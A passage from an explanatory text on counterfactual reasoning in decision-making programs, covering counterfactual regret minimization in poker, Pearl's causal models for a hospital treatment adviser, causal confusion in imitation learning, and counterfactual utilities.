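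The weights leave out the player's own chance of reaching the information set and count the player's earlier moves as certain, as if the player had tried to get there. To see why, suppose player 1 always bets with the 3, but would toss a coin between folding and calling if it passed and then faced a bet. Player 2 folds the 1 to a bet, calls with the 2, and always bets after a pass. Betting the 3 then earns player 1 an average of 1.5 chips. Passing would earn only 0.5 with the coin toss, but 2 if player 1 always called afterwards.

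If the program multiplied the regrets by player 1's own chance of passing, which is zero, it would never revise the coin toss, and passing would keep looking worse than betting. The T-junction robot stays stuck on the left for the same reason, because it never turns right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise explains that leaving out the player's own probability lets the program keep learning about places it rarely visits. CFR first corrects the plan for the second turn and can then calculate that passing is better. It doesn't need to pass in a real game to do this, because it has the rules and both players' strategies.

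The program varies one action at one information set and holds fixed the odds of each deal, the opponent's strategy and its own play at every other information set. As in chess, the rules determine what follows from a move, so a different choice by the player never implies different cards.

### Turning regrets into a strategy

The *regret* of an action is its value minus the average value of the player's current strategy at that information set. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 0 and −1, and the player chooses each with equal probability. The average is 1/3, so the regrets are 5/3, −1/3 and −4/3.

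The program adds up each action's regrets over all the rounds so far. In the next round, it plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. If no total is positive, it plays every action equally often. This rule is called *regret matching*. In the example, only the first action has a positive regret, so the program plays it every time in the second round.

Suppose the opponent then changes its strategy, and the actions are worth −1, 3 and 0. The program is getting −1, so the new regrets are 0, 4 and 1, and the totals become 5/3, 11/3 and −1/3. In the third round, the program plays the first action with probability 5/16 and the second with probability 11/16.

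In Kuhn poker, both players use this rule at every information set. They start by passing and betting equally often everywhere, and they update their strategies at the end of each round, taking all six deals into account. The table follows player 1's first decision when holding the 1. A bet with this card is a pure bluff. The payoffs are averages for hands where player 1 has the 1. (The formula would multiply them all by 1/3, the chance of drawing that card, which makes no difference to the proportions.)

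| Round | Chance of betting | Payoff of betting | Payoff of passing | Average payoff | Total regret, betting | Total regret, passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.875 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.375 | −2 | −1 | −1.375 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1.25 | 1 |

In the first round, player 2 folds to half of the bluffs and calls the other half, so bluffing yields an average of (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 chips. Passing does worse, partly because when player 2 bets, player 1 still calls half the time with a card that can't win. So in the second round, player 1 always bluffs. But player 2 has been learning too and now always calls with the 2 and the 3, so every bluff loses 2 chips. By the fourth round, player 1 has stopped bluffing.

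The definition of counterfactual value implies that player 2 should call with the 2 only if player 1 bets with the 1 more than a third as often as with the 3. If player 1 never bluffs but sometimes bets with the 3, player 2 should fold the 2. Player 1 then loses only 0.5 on average by bluffing with the 1, compared with 1 by passing, so bluffing is again the better choice.

The strategies therefore swing back and forth, and the strategy from any single round may be poor. The average of the strategies over all rounds approaches good play, but the last strategy need not, which Neller and Lanctot say is what people most often misunderstand about CFR. The average gives a round more weight at an information set if the player's own moves were more likely to lead there in that round. After four rounds, player 1's average chance of bluffing with the 1 is 0.47, which is still too high.

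### What the theorem guarantees

Let the player's *total regret* be the extra amount that the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight, would have won against the strategies the opponent used over all the rounds. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that, in a game where players remember their own past moves and what they knew when they made them,

total regret ≤ Σ R⁺(I),

where the sum runs over the player's information sets and R⁺(I) is the largest total regret of any action at I, or zero if none is positive. The program can therefore work on each information set separately, and if it keeps all these small regrets low, the large one has to be low as well.

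To see why, imagine a player who uses the best strategy for the first decision in a hand and the current strategy after that. The player then uses the best strategy for the first two decisions, and so on until it uses the best strategy throughout. Each step changes the action at some information sets and leaves later play unchanged, as the regret calculation does. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) outlines a proof of this kind.

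The gain from each change depends on how likely the player is to reach that information set. The weights in the formula account for the cards and the opponent. The probability that the player makes the moves leading there is either 1 or 0, because the best strategy need not be random and a player who remembers everything can have arrived by only one series of their own moves. If that probability is 1, the gain over all rounds equals the total regret of the action that the best strategy takes there, and if it is 0, there is no gain, so the gain is at most R⁺(I) in both cases.

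Regret matching keeps every R⁺(I) from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds, T, whatever the opponent does. The average regret per round is therefore at most

Δ · n · √m / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the best and worst payoffs, n is the number of the player's information sets, and m is the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker, Δ is 4, n is 6 and m is 2, which gives about 34/√T. To be sure of an average regret below 0.01 chips, you would need about 11.5 million rounds. This is a worst-case promise, and Neller and Lanctot's program runs for only a million.

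In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, low regret for both players leads to good play. Suppose player 1 has lost an average of 0.05 chips per round, and both players have an average regret of 0.01. Then no strategy would have earned player 1 more than −0.04 chips per round against player 2's average strategy, and none would have earned player 2 more than 0.06 against player 1's. Player 1's average strategy therefore never does worse than −0.06. If both use their average strategies, player 1 gets between −0.06 and −0.04, and neither player can gain more than 0.02 by switching. As the regrets shrink, the two strategies approach a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain anything by switching alone.

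### Replacing the weights

Suppose a programmer changes only how the program weighs player 1's possible cards when player 2 faces a bet, giving the two cards equal weight. Player 1 bets 90 percent of the time with the 3 and 10 percent of the time with the 1. With the 2, the altered program calculates that calling breaks even on average and folding loses 1 chip, so it always calls. But nine out of ten of these bets come from the 3, so calling actually loses 1.6 chips on average. After a thousand such bets, the program is 600 chips worse off than if it had folded, yet its total regret for folding is still negative.

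This program has alternatives, payoffs and running totals, which it updates by the correct rule. But the proof no longer applies to it, because its numbers don't measure what the best strategy would have gained. Some changes to the weights would have been harmless. For example, doubling all the weights at one information set in every round would have left the strategy there unchanged, since regret matching uses only proportions.

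The guarantee also fails if the player forgets things. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) constructs a game in which a forgetful player can have no regret at any information set and still do arbitrarily worse than the −1 that a good strategy would guarantee. A player that can't distinguish two histories of its own moves has to use one strategy for both, and a change that helps after one may hurt after the other. Programmers still sometimes make their programs forget information to save memory.

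### Hold'em

Zinkevich and colleagues applied CFR to heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they grouped similar hands to get a simplified game with 1.65 × 10¹² states. After 2 billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, they had a strategy that lost 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand to the strongest possible opponent in the simplified game, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who always folds. The general bound would have been useless here, since it allows an average regret hundreds of times larger than the range of payoffs, but they proved a tighter one for poker.

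But the strongest opponent in the simplified game may be far from the strongest in the real one, as they warned, so a value that is nearly perfect for the simplified game can be poor for the real one. Researchers later found a way to measure how much a program would lose to the strongest opponent in the real game. The same university's entry in the 2007 computer poker championship, also built with a form of CFR, would lose 298 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (In this game, a big blind is the same size as a small bet.)

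*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2015 article, describes Cepheus, a program that did without the simplification. It worked on the full game, which has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ once symmetrical ones count as one, and used a variant called CFR+, which raises any negative regret total to zero after each round. The Kuhn poker example shows why this helps. By the end of round 3, player 2's total regret for folding the 2 is −1.44. Player 1 then stops bluffing, but round 4 adds only 0.17 to that total, so at this pace player 2 would keep calling for about nine more rounds. With CFR+, a player returns to an action that has looked bad as soon as it proves useful.

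The computation ran for 1,579 rounds on 200 computers, taking 68.5 days and 900 processor-core years. Bowling and colleagues used the final strategy instead of the average because they found it harder to beat. The strongest possible opponent could win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand against it. The researchers call the game "essentially weakly solved" because someone could play that opponent's strategy against Cepheus for 12 hours a day for 70 years without being able to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the program was imperfect.

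Cepheus also played against older programs. One from 2009 could lose 441 thousandths of a big blind per hand in the worst case, but it lost only 19 thousandths per hand to Cepheus, which doesn't look for its opponents' mistakes. Winning matches is therefore weak evidence that a program assigns the right values to moves.

No-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to go through even once. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program that first used a sampling version of CFR to compute a rough strategy for a simplified game. In each practice hand, one player tried out the possible actions while the other followed its current strategy. The program often skipped actions with very negative regret, which made it about three times faster. During a real hand, Libratus calculated a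 more detailed strategy for the later betting rounds.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a margin that luck would produce about once in 5,000 such matches if the hands were independent. Its final lead was $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Another program, DeepStack, beat professionals at about the same time, though they did not specialise in the two-player game. It used a neural network to estimate values partway through a hand.

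Later programs combined these ideas with trained networks. According to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ReBeL unified the approaches of Libratus and DeepStack, and Ataraxos combined self-play with search to reach a "vastly superhuman" level at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Researchers are still making CFR faster, and *GPU-CFR* (2026) claims an 80-fold speed-up on graphics processors.

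### When the opponent would have changed

CFR needs the rules of the game, including the odds of each deal and the payoff at the end of every hand. It also holds the opponent's strategy fixed in each comparison. The theorem allows the opponent to change strategy between rounds, but total regret compares the player's results with what another strategy would have won against the *same* series of opponent strategies. It leaves out how the opponent would have adapted to that other strategy. This omission matters less for an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game like poker, because its guarantee holds against every opponent. The comparison becomes doubtful if the opponent's choice depends on the procedure the agent uses to choose, as in Newcomb's problem.

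Holding the opponent's strategy fixed can do harm in poker too. Some earlier programs recalculated the rest of a hand on the assumption that the opponent had been following the program's precomputed strategy. Brown and Sandholm tested this approach on smaller versions of hold'em. In one, it cut worst-case losses from 91 to 5.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but in another it raised them from 41 to 397. Libratus instead looked for a new strategy that would leave the opponent no better off than the old one did, with allowances for estimates and for hands the opponent was unlikely to hold. In the same two games, this method gave worst-case losses of 23 and 10.

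When players share some interests, low regret no longer leads to equilibrium in the same way. Neller and Lanctot use the example of Monica and Gary, who want to spend an evening together. Monica prefers a film and Gary a football game. If they go to the same place, the one who prefers it receives 2 and the other receives 1, but if they go to different places, both get nothing. If they go to the film together one week and the game the next, each averages 1.5. Neither has any regret, since Monica would have averaged only 1 by going to the film every week while Gary kept alternating.

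Under their average strategies, though, each of them chooses the film half the time, with no weeks specified. If they follow these strategies independently, they end up in different places half the time, and each averages only 0.75. Monica could then get 1 by always choosing the film, so the averages aren't an equilibrium. The original arrangement worked because their choices were coordinated, and averaging each person's choices separately loses that coordination.

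The two-player guarantee doesn't hold for games with more players either. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, although *SpinGPT* (2025) notes that one top professional finished roughly even. Those results are the only support for Pluribus's strategy, since no theorem limits how much five opponents could win from it.

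## A treatment adviser that learns from doctors' records

A poker program can calculate the value of moves it did not make because it has the rules of the game. A hospital has no such rules, but a designer might try to estimate the payoffs of treatments from the hospital's records of what its doctors did and how their patients fared.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that advises whether to give a patient a certain treatment. Half of the patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. The doctors can see which are which, and they treat 90 percent of the severe cases but only 10 percent of the mild ones. The treatment helps both groups. Among mild patients, 95 percent recover with it and 90 percent without it. Among severe patients, 50 percent recover with it and 20 percent without it. For 2,000 patients, that gives:

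| Patients | Number | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 900 | 450 |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 20 |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 95 |
| Mild, untreated | 900 | 810 |

The doctors didn't record how ill anyone was, so the adviser has data only on whether each patient had the treatment and whether they recovered. Of the 1,000 treated patients, 450 + 95 = 545 recovered, or 54.5 percent. Of the 1,000 untreated patients, 20 + 810 = 830 recovered, or 83 percent. The adviser sets U(treat) = 0.545 and U(don't treat) = 0.83, and advises against the treatment.

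Both numbers are correct for past patients, but they don't correctly predict what would happen if the hospital acted on them. If nobody were treated, 200 of the 1,000 severe patients and 900 of the 1,000 mild ones would recover, or 55 percent overall. If everybody were treated, 500 and 950 would recover, or 72.5 percent. The advice therefore has a regret of 17.5 recoveries per hundred patients. It is also worse than leaving the decisions to the doctors, since 1,375 of their 2,000 patients recovered, or 68.75 percent.

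Experience wouldn't correct the adviser. Once the hospital stopped using the treatment, the recovery rate among untreated patients would fall from 83 percent to 55 percent. That is still higher than the 54.5 percent for treated patients, which would never change because nobody would be getting the treatment.

The adviser calculated its figures by *conditioning*, which means updating on the fact that a patient had the treatment. That fact is also evidence about severity, because 900 of the 1,000 treated patients were severely ill. If the records had included severity, the same method would have recommended treatment for both severe and mild patients, and advised against it only when a patient's severity was unknown. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, lists similar absurdities. An agent that chose by conditioning would avoid the doctor, because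 people who go are more likely to be seriously ill, and would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

### Cutting the arrows into the action

Pearl's remedy is to compute the payoffs from a *causal model*. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define one as having four parts. There are the variables that the model explains, and *background variables*, which depend on things outside it. Each explained variable has a function that computes it from its direct causes, called its *parents*, and from background variables. Finally, there is a probability distribution over the background variables. For the hospital, we can write:

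- Severity S is "severe" if U₁ < 0.5, and otherwise "mild".
- Treatment T is "treated" if U₂ < 0.9 for a severe patient, or if U₂ < 0.1 for a mild one.
- Recovery R happens if U₃ is less than the recovery rate for that severity and treatment.

Here U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. They stand for everything else that affects who falls ill, what the doctors decide and who gets better. In a diagram of this model, arrows run from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery and from treatment to recovery.

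An *intervention* replaces the function for one variable with a constant and leaves the other functions alone. Pearl writes do(T = treated) for setting the treatment by hand. This cuts the arrow from severity to treatment, so the fact that a patient is having the treatment no longer carries any information about how ill they are. Half of the treated patients are now severe, as in the whole population. The chance of recovery is

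P(R | do(T = t)) = Σ P(R | s, t) · P(s),

where the sum runs over the two severities s. This is the *adjustment formula*. It gives 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.725 with the treatment and 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55 without it, so the adviser now recommends the treatment. Conditioning uses P(s | t) instead of P(s), and gives 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.545 and 0.20 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.83. The two calculations differ only in how many severe patients they assume.

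Pearl also gives a form of the formula that works directly on the records. You divide each patient's weight by the chance that the doctors would have made the choice they did for a patient like that. The 450 severe patients who recovered after treatment count as 450/0.9 = 500, and the 95 mild ones count as 95/0.1 = 950. Together they make 1,450 out of 2,000, which is 72.5 percent again. The doctors treated few of the mild patients, so each one they treated gets a lot of weight, and in a smaller hospital the answer might depend on two or three people.

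This gives a designer a rule for Goodman's problem of which facts to keep. She keeps the background variables and every function except the one that determines the action, then recomputes everything that depends on the action. For the smoke-sensing robot, she cuts the arrow from the sensor to the wheels, so the building stays free of smoke and turning right yields nothing. Pearl presents this "mini-surgery" as an exact version of Lewis's small miracle.

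The method is at most a partial reduction in Salamon's sense. Given a causal model, an engineer can build a circuit that computes the "woulds", so the method reduces one kind of "would" to a calculation on that model. But someone still has to obtain the model, and its arrows already encode which variables would change if someone changed another. Bareinboim and colleagues don't claim to explain causation in terms of anything simpler.

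### What the records leave out

Imagine another hospital where doctors decide whom to treat by tossing a coin, and the treatment lowers the recovery rate from 83 percent to 54.5 percent, however ill patients are to begin with. Its treatment and recovery records would look exactly like the first hospital's, but here the adviser would be right to advise against the treatment. Records from more patients wouldn't help it tell the two hospitals apart.

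Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from observing a system don't determine what interventions on it would do. Relying on such data can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. In one of their examples, a symptom occurs only in people with natural resistance to a disease, and doctors tend to prescribe a drug to patients with the symptom. About 74 percent of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody did.

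Adding a column for severity isn't enough either. Suppose the doctors chose at random, and the column describes how ill the patients were a week *after* the decision. The table at the start of this section could then contain exactly the same numbers, but they would mean that the treatment leaves 90 percent of patients severely ill, compared with 10 percent of those who go without. The correct payoffs would be 54.5 percent with treatment and 83 percent without. Anyone who applied the adjustment formula would get 72.5 and 55 instead, and recommend a harmful treatment. The designer has to know that severity came before the treatment, which she can't learn from the table.

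She also has to know that the doctors weren't responding to anything else that affects recovery, such as age. She can avoid most of these difficulties if she can run a randomised trial. A coin toss replaces the doctors' decision, so severity no longer influences treatment in the hospital itself. The records then show recovery rates of 72.5 and 55 percent, even if nobody knows that severity matters.

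A trial won't help if the alternatives are vague. Pearl imagines diners who wish they had asked their taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. Drivers take 80 percent of their passengers to the first restaurant and 10 percent to each of the others, but these percentages don't settle where passengers would go if drivers had to avoid the first. If every driver has the same odds, passengers would split evenly between the second and third. But if one driver in ten takes everybody to the third, and the rest take eight passengers in nine to the first and one in nine to the second, 90 percent would end up at the second. An adviser with the option "give one of the other two drugs" has the same problem, because the option's payoff depends on who picks the drug and how.

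The designer must also decide which variable is the *choice node*, the one that the program sets by hand. For the adviser this is plainly the treatment, but it is much less obvious when someone else predicts the agent's choice, as in Newcomb's problem. (Some trained agents may pick up parts of a causal model that nobody wrote down for them.)

### Copying the doctors instead

A designer who doubts her payoffs might have the program imitate the doctors. *Imitation learning* trains a program to predict what an expert would do in each situation and then do it. The program doesn't need to compare payoffs, so it isn't a CSA, but it can still mistake an effect for a cause.

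Suppose the records contain a billing code that clerks enter whenever a patient has the treatment. An imitator could predict the doctors' choices perfectly by checking for the code. With new patients, it would look for the code before anyone had entered it, so it would never treat anybody.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the same mistake in a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It does well on recordings of human drivers, but when it drives by itself the light never comes on, because it is waiting for the light before it brakes. An imitator that can't see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians, and drives better.

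They tested this on five simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Some imitators could also see the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. These imitators needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. Yet every imitator predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings it hadn't trained on. In Pong, the imitators that saw the previous action played worse than the others even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

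The same pattern appeared in a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reanalysed. An imitator that could see where its car had been made better predictions than one that couldn't, but on the simulated road it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with the other's 3.4.

Correcting the mistake starts with training a single network to imitate the expert from any subset of the observed variables. Since n variables have 2ⁿ subsets, training uses a different random subset each time. The next step is to find the subset of variables the expert actually relies on. One way is to run the program with different subsets, record the total score from each run, and estimate how much each variable helps or hurts. The other is to find situations where the subsets lead to different actions and ask the expert what to do there.

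In the two simpler tasks, this recovered the right variables after a few dozen runs or a small number of questions. DAgger, a standard method that keeps asking the expert about the situations the imitator gets into, needed hundreds of questions for the car and tens of thousands for the hopping robot. In the Atari games, asking the expert didn't work, but learning from scores brought performance on Pong and UpNDown up to the level of an imitator that had never seen the symbol. The researchers had planted the misleading variable in all of these tasks.

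*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticizes the original method for needing access to the environment and having to consider exponentially many subsets. Its own method uses only recordings and focuses on one common case, in which the imitator sees its recent history and repeats its last action. The original method also needed each variable to carry separate information. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the variables together in the valley task, the score fell from −137 to −145 if the program learned from its own runs, and from −140 to −165 if it asked the expert. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) disputes that this separation is always necessary.

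Researchers are still looking for ways to get imitators to act on the right causes. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where human demonstrators looked, assuming that people look at what they respond to. This won't help if the imitator can't observe the expert's reasons at all, a case that *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) considers. Removing one misleading variable can also lead an imitator to rely on another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a program for flying a drone learned to copy its own last command. When the designers hid that command, the program relied instead on the drone's measured velocity, which was roughly what the command had produced.

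### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

An imitator can go wrong even if it has learned the doctors' behaviour perfectly. Suppose the adviser treats patients itself, making a new decision each day. On the first day it has no information about how severe a patient's case is, so it predicts that a doctor would be equally likely to treat or not, and it chooses at random. Suppose it treats the patient. On the second day, it sees the treatment on the chart and updates as if a doctor had chosen it. It now gives the patient a 90 percent chance of being severe and predicts that a doctor would treat again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the adviser treats again, its estimate that the patient is severe rises to almost 99 percent, although neither treatment is evidence of severity, because the first was chosen at random and the second followed from it.

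*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this a *self-delusion*. Its simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A program has learned from an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. When the program picks a box at random, it infers that the prize must be inside, because the expert would have opened only the box with the prize. It therefore predicts a certain win whichever box it picks, although its real chance is one half.

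The correction is to treat the program's own past actions as interventions. After an action a and an observation o, the probability of a hidden fact θ should be proportional to

P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

Ordinary conditioning also multiplies this by P(a | θ), the chance that the expert would have chosen a if θ were true. That factor belongs in the formula when the expert chose the action, but not when the program did, because the program's own choice is not evidence about θ. The program can still learn about θ from the action's effects.

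Ortega and colleagues show the difference with a row of five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert in the program's model chooses the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the program tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so the program should lower the probability that it is. But if the program also treats its own choice as the expert's, it counts that choice as six times as likely if machine 3 is the best. Together, the two updates make machine 3 twice as probable as any other machine to be the best. The program is then more likely to try machine 3 again, and each try raises that probability further, even if it wins nothing.

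They ran each version three times for twenty rounds. The program that conditioned on its own actions settled on the wrong machine in two of its three runs. In one, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. The program that treated its actions as interventions tried several machines and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each run.

A language model can have the same problem because it predicts each sentence from text that includes its own earlier sentences. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its guess as evidence that they are. They expect the effect to be small when the observations already reveal the hidden facts, as when the prompt includes the menu.

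A program can learn to avoid the mistake if it acts during training and an expert then says what they would have done at the same point. The training penalises the program for giving a low probability to the expert's choice, but the conversation or game continues from what the program did. Recordings alone don't allow this, because if the program chooses differently from the doctor on the first day, the records don't show what would have happened next to that patient. The records of another patient who got the program's choice on the first day can't show this either, because the doctor may have made that choice for a reason that doesn't apply to the first patient. More recordings don't solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues considered open in 2021.

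A predictive model can also choose badly when asked for actions that lead to success. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) considers training data in which a few agents play perfectly and most play badly. In such data, a move that wins only with perfect play afterwards will usually have led to defeat. The model therefore predicts defeat, correctly for the agents in its data, and avoids a move that the best player would make. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) puts de Haan's misleading dashboard and Ortega's delusions in one framework, where a hidden factor affects both the action and something else that the imitator sees.

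### What would have happened to this patient

The adviser needs to know what would happen if it treated the next patient. People sometimes ask instead about a patient whose case is over. For example, the family of a severely ill woman who went without the treatment and did not recover may ask whether it would have cured her. Their question is about a *counterfactual*, an alternative to what actually happened to a particular person.

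Pearl answers such questions in three steps. The first, *abduction*, uses what happened to work out what the background variables must have been. In the hospital model, a severe patient recovers without treatment if U₃ is below 0.2. This patient didn't recover, so her U₃ was somewhere between 0.2 and 1. The second step, *action*, sets T to "treated", as in an intervention. The third, *prediction*, runs the altered model with the background variables from the first step. With the treatment, she would have recovered if U₃ was below 0.5, and the chance of that is

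(0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 37.5 percent.

A new severe patient has a 50 percent chance of recovering with the treatment. The woman's chance is lower because her failure to recover suggests that she was harder to cure than most.

But this answer depends on an assumption nobody checked about how recovery with the treatment relates to recovery without it. The model uses the same random number for both. If two unrelated numbers decided the outcomes instead, her failure to recover without the treatment would not be evidence about how she would have responded to it, and her chance would go back up to 50 percent. Or suppose that untreated patients recover when U₃ is below 0.2 but treated ones recover when it is *above* 0.5, so that the treatment prevents recovery in everyone who would have recovered without it. Her chance is then 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. All three models predict the same recovery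 rates for treated and untreated patients, whether the doctors choose the treatment or a coin flip decides it.

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2021) gives a starker example. In a perfect randomised trial, 10 percent of the patients who take a drug die, and so do 10 percent of those who don't. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10 percent of people and kill another 10 percent. Adding a million patients to the trial wouldn't reveal which is true, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. If the drug also relieves pain, the difference matters a good deal to a patient deciding whether to take it, even though the death rate is the same either way.

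Records of what people chose for themselves can help here. Suppose that outside the trial, everyone who chose the drug survived and so did everyone who avoided it. The drug must then make a difference to some people, since 10 percent of patients died when a coin flip determined their treatment and none died when they could choose. If instead everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived, the drug can't save anybody, because a person it saves would live with it and die without it.

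Mueller and Pearl also work through a less extreme case. In a trial, 49 percent of men survive with a drug and 21 percent without it, and the figures for women are nearly the same. Outside the trial, where men choose for themselves whether to take the drug, 70 percent survive. Only 21 percent would survive if none of them took it, so at least 49 percent must survive only because they took it. The share can't be higher, because only 49 percent would survive if all of them took it. So the drug saves exactly 49 percent of men. But it raised men's survival in the trial by only 28 percentage points, so it must also kill 21 percent of them. The same method shows that the drug saves 28 percent of women and kills none.

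These calculations assume that people respond to the drug the same way inside and outside the trial, and that both sets of data come from the same population. Mueller and Pearl chose the numbers so that the upper and lower limits would be equal. Usually the data give only a range, as they did for the untreated woman.

Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, question whether the imagined world should share its background variables with the actual one. Pearl's three steps require it to share all of them, whereas their mathematics allows it to share all, some or none. It can also deal with questions that involve no intervention. Suppose a student skipped a revision class and failed. We can ask whether she would have passed if the teachers had forced her to attend, which is an intervention, or if she had been the sort of student who turned up, which is not. The second question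 resembles the claim that Fred would have jumped only with a net below him. Finding out how much the two worlds share is no easier with this approach, but the designer has to state an assumption about it that was previously hidden.

### Learning from past cases

The adviser can advise the next patient without individual counterfactuals, but the designer may want them when she uses past cases to improve it. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing et al., 2018) describes a way to do this. The program takes a recorded episode and infers the background variables from everything that happened in it. It then replaces the old policy with a new one and runs the episode again in its causal model. The average result over many episodes estimates how good the new policy is. The program can also use the replays to improve its policy, collect new episodes with the improved version, and repeat.

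Replaying real cases can be better than simulating new ones. Suppose the designer's model assumes that half the patients are severely ill, but in this hospital 80 percent are. If she simulates new patients, she predicts a recovery rate of 72.5 percent with the treatment. If she instead replays real cases whose charts show the severity, she gets the correct rate of 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 59 percent, because 80 percent of those cases are severe.

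The uncertainty about individuals also disappears from the average. Take 100 severe patients who went untreated, of whom 20 recovered. In the model with one random number, all 20 would also have recovered with the treatment, as would 37.5 percent of the other 80, for a total of 50. In the model where the treatment prevents every recovery that would have happened without it, none of the 20 would have recovered with it, but 62.5 percent of the other 80 would have, again a total of 50. So the designer can use hindsight to judge a policy without knowing which model is right. But the choice of model matters if she wants to identify the patients whom a better decision would have saved, for example to review their doctors' choices.

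Oberst and Sontag offered a standard way of making that assumption in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). Their model can handle any number of possible outcomes. Each outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score happens. To simulate a different treatment, the program keeps random numbers that fit what actually happened, substitutes the outcome probabilities under the new treatment, and finds which outcome then has the highest score.

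As a result, a patient's outcome can change only if the alternative has become more likely relative to it. If the treatment raises the chance of recovery, anyone who recovered without it would also have recovered with it. For the untreated woman, the model gives 37.5 percent, the lowest of the three answers. The drug with a 10 percent death rate in both groups leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model implies that it has no effect on anyone. The model uses only the trial data, and Mueller and Pearl showed that those data alone can't support that conclusion. The assumption is reasonable for many treatments, but a designer who uses it should have some medical reason to think that it holds for hers.

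### Payoffs for things that did not happen

So far, the payoff has depended only on what happens to the patient. Some people think it should also depend on what would have happened otherwise. A doctor might consider it worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died. If she counts each death the drug causes as three times as bad as a death it could have prevented, then giving Mueller and Pearl's drug to 100 men scores 49 − 3 × 21 = −14, and giving it to 100 women scores +28. She would recommend it to women but not to men, although both groups have the same survival rates in the trial.

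Critics have argued that payoffs like this are incoherent. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, discuss an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil in which someone must play Russian roulette with one of two guns. The first kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7. The player gets a payoff of 1 for surviving with the first gun when the second would have killed him, and ½ for surviving with the second when the first would have killed him. If the two outcomes are independent, the expected payoff is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 for the first gun and ½ × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42 for the second, so he chooses the first gun even though it is more likely to kill him.

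Koch and colleagues reply that the same payoffs can be sensible elsewhere. In a bail decision, release and cash bail take the place of the guns, and arrest for a new crime before trial takes the place of death. A judge might accept a slightly higher rate of arrests because she thinks it worse for the state to impose bail on someone who would have been better off without it than to miss a chance to prevent a crime.

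They also prove that such payoffs can satisfy the standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which require, among other things, that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For this to work, the agent's preferences must cover complete descriptions that include what each option would have led to. If the descriptions include only what actually happens, the same preferences can violate the axioms. An agent comparing options two at a time can then even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

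This shows that such preferences can be coherent, but not that anyone *should* have them. As Koch and colleagues acknowledge, the proof just applies the usual theorem to a longer list of outcomes. A preference for the deadlier gun is also coherent by this standard.

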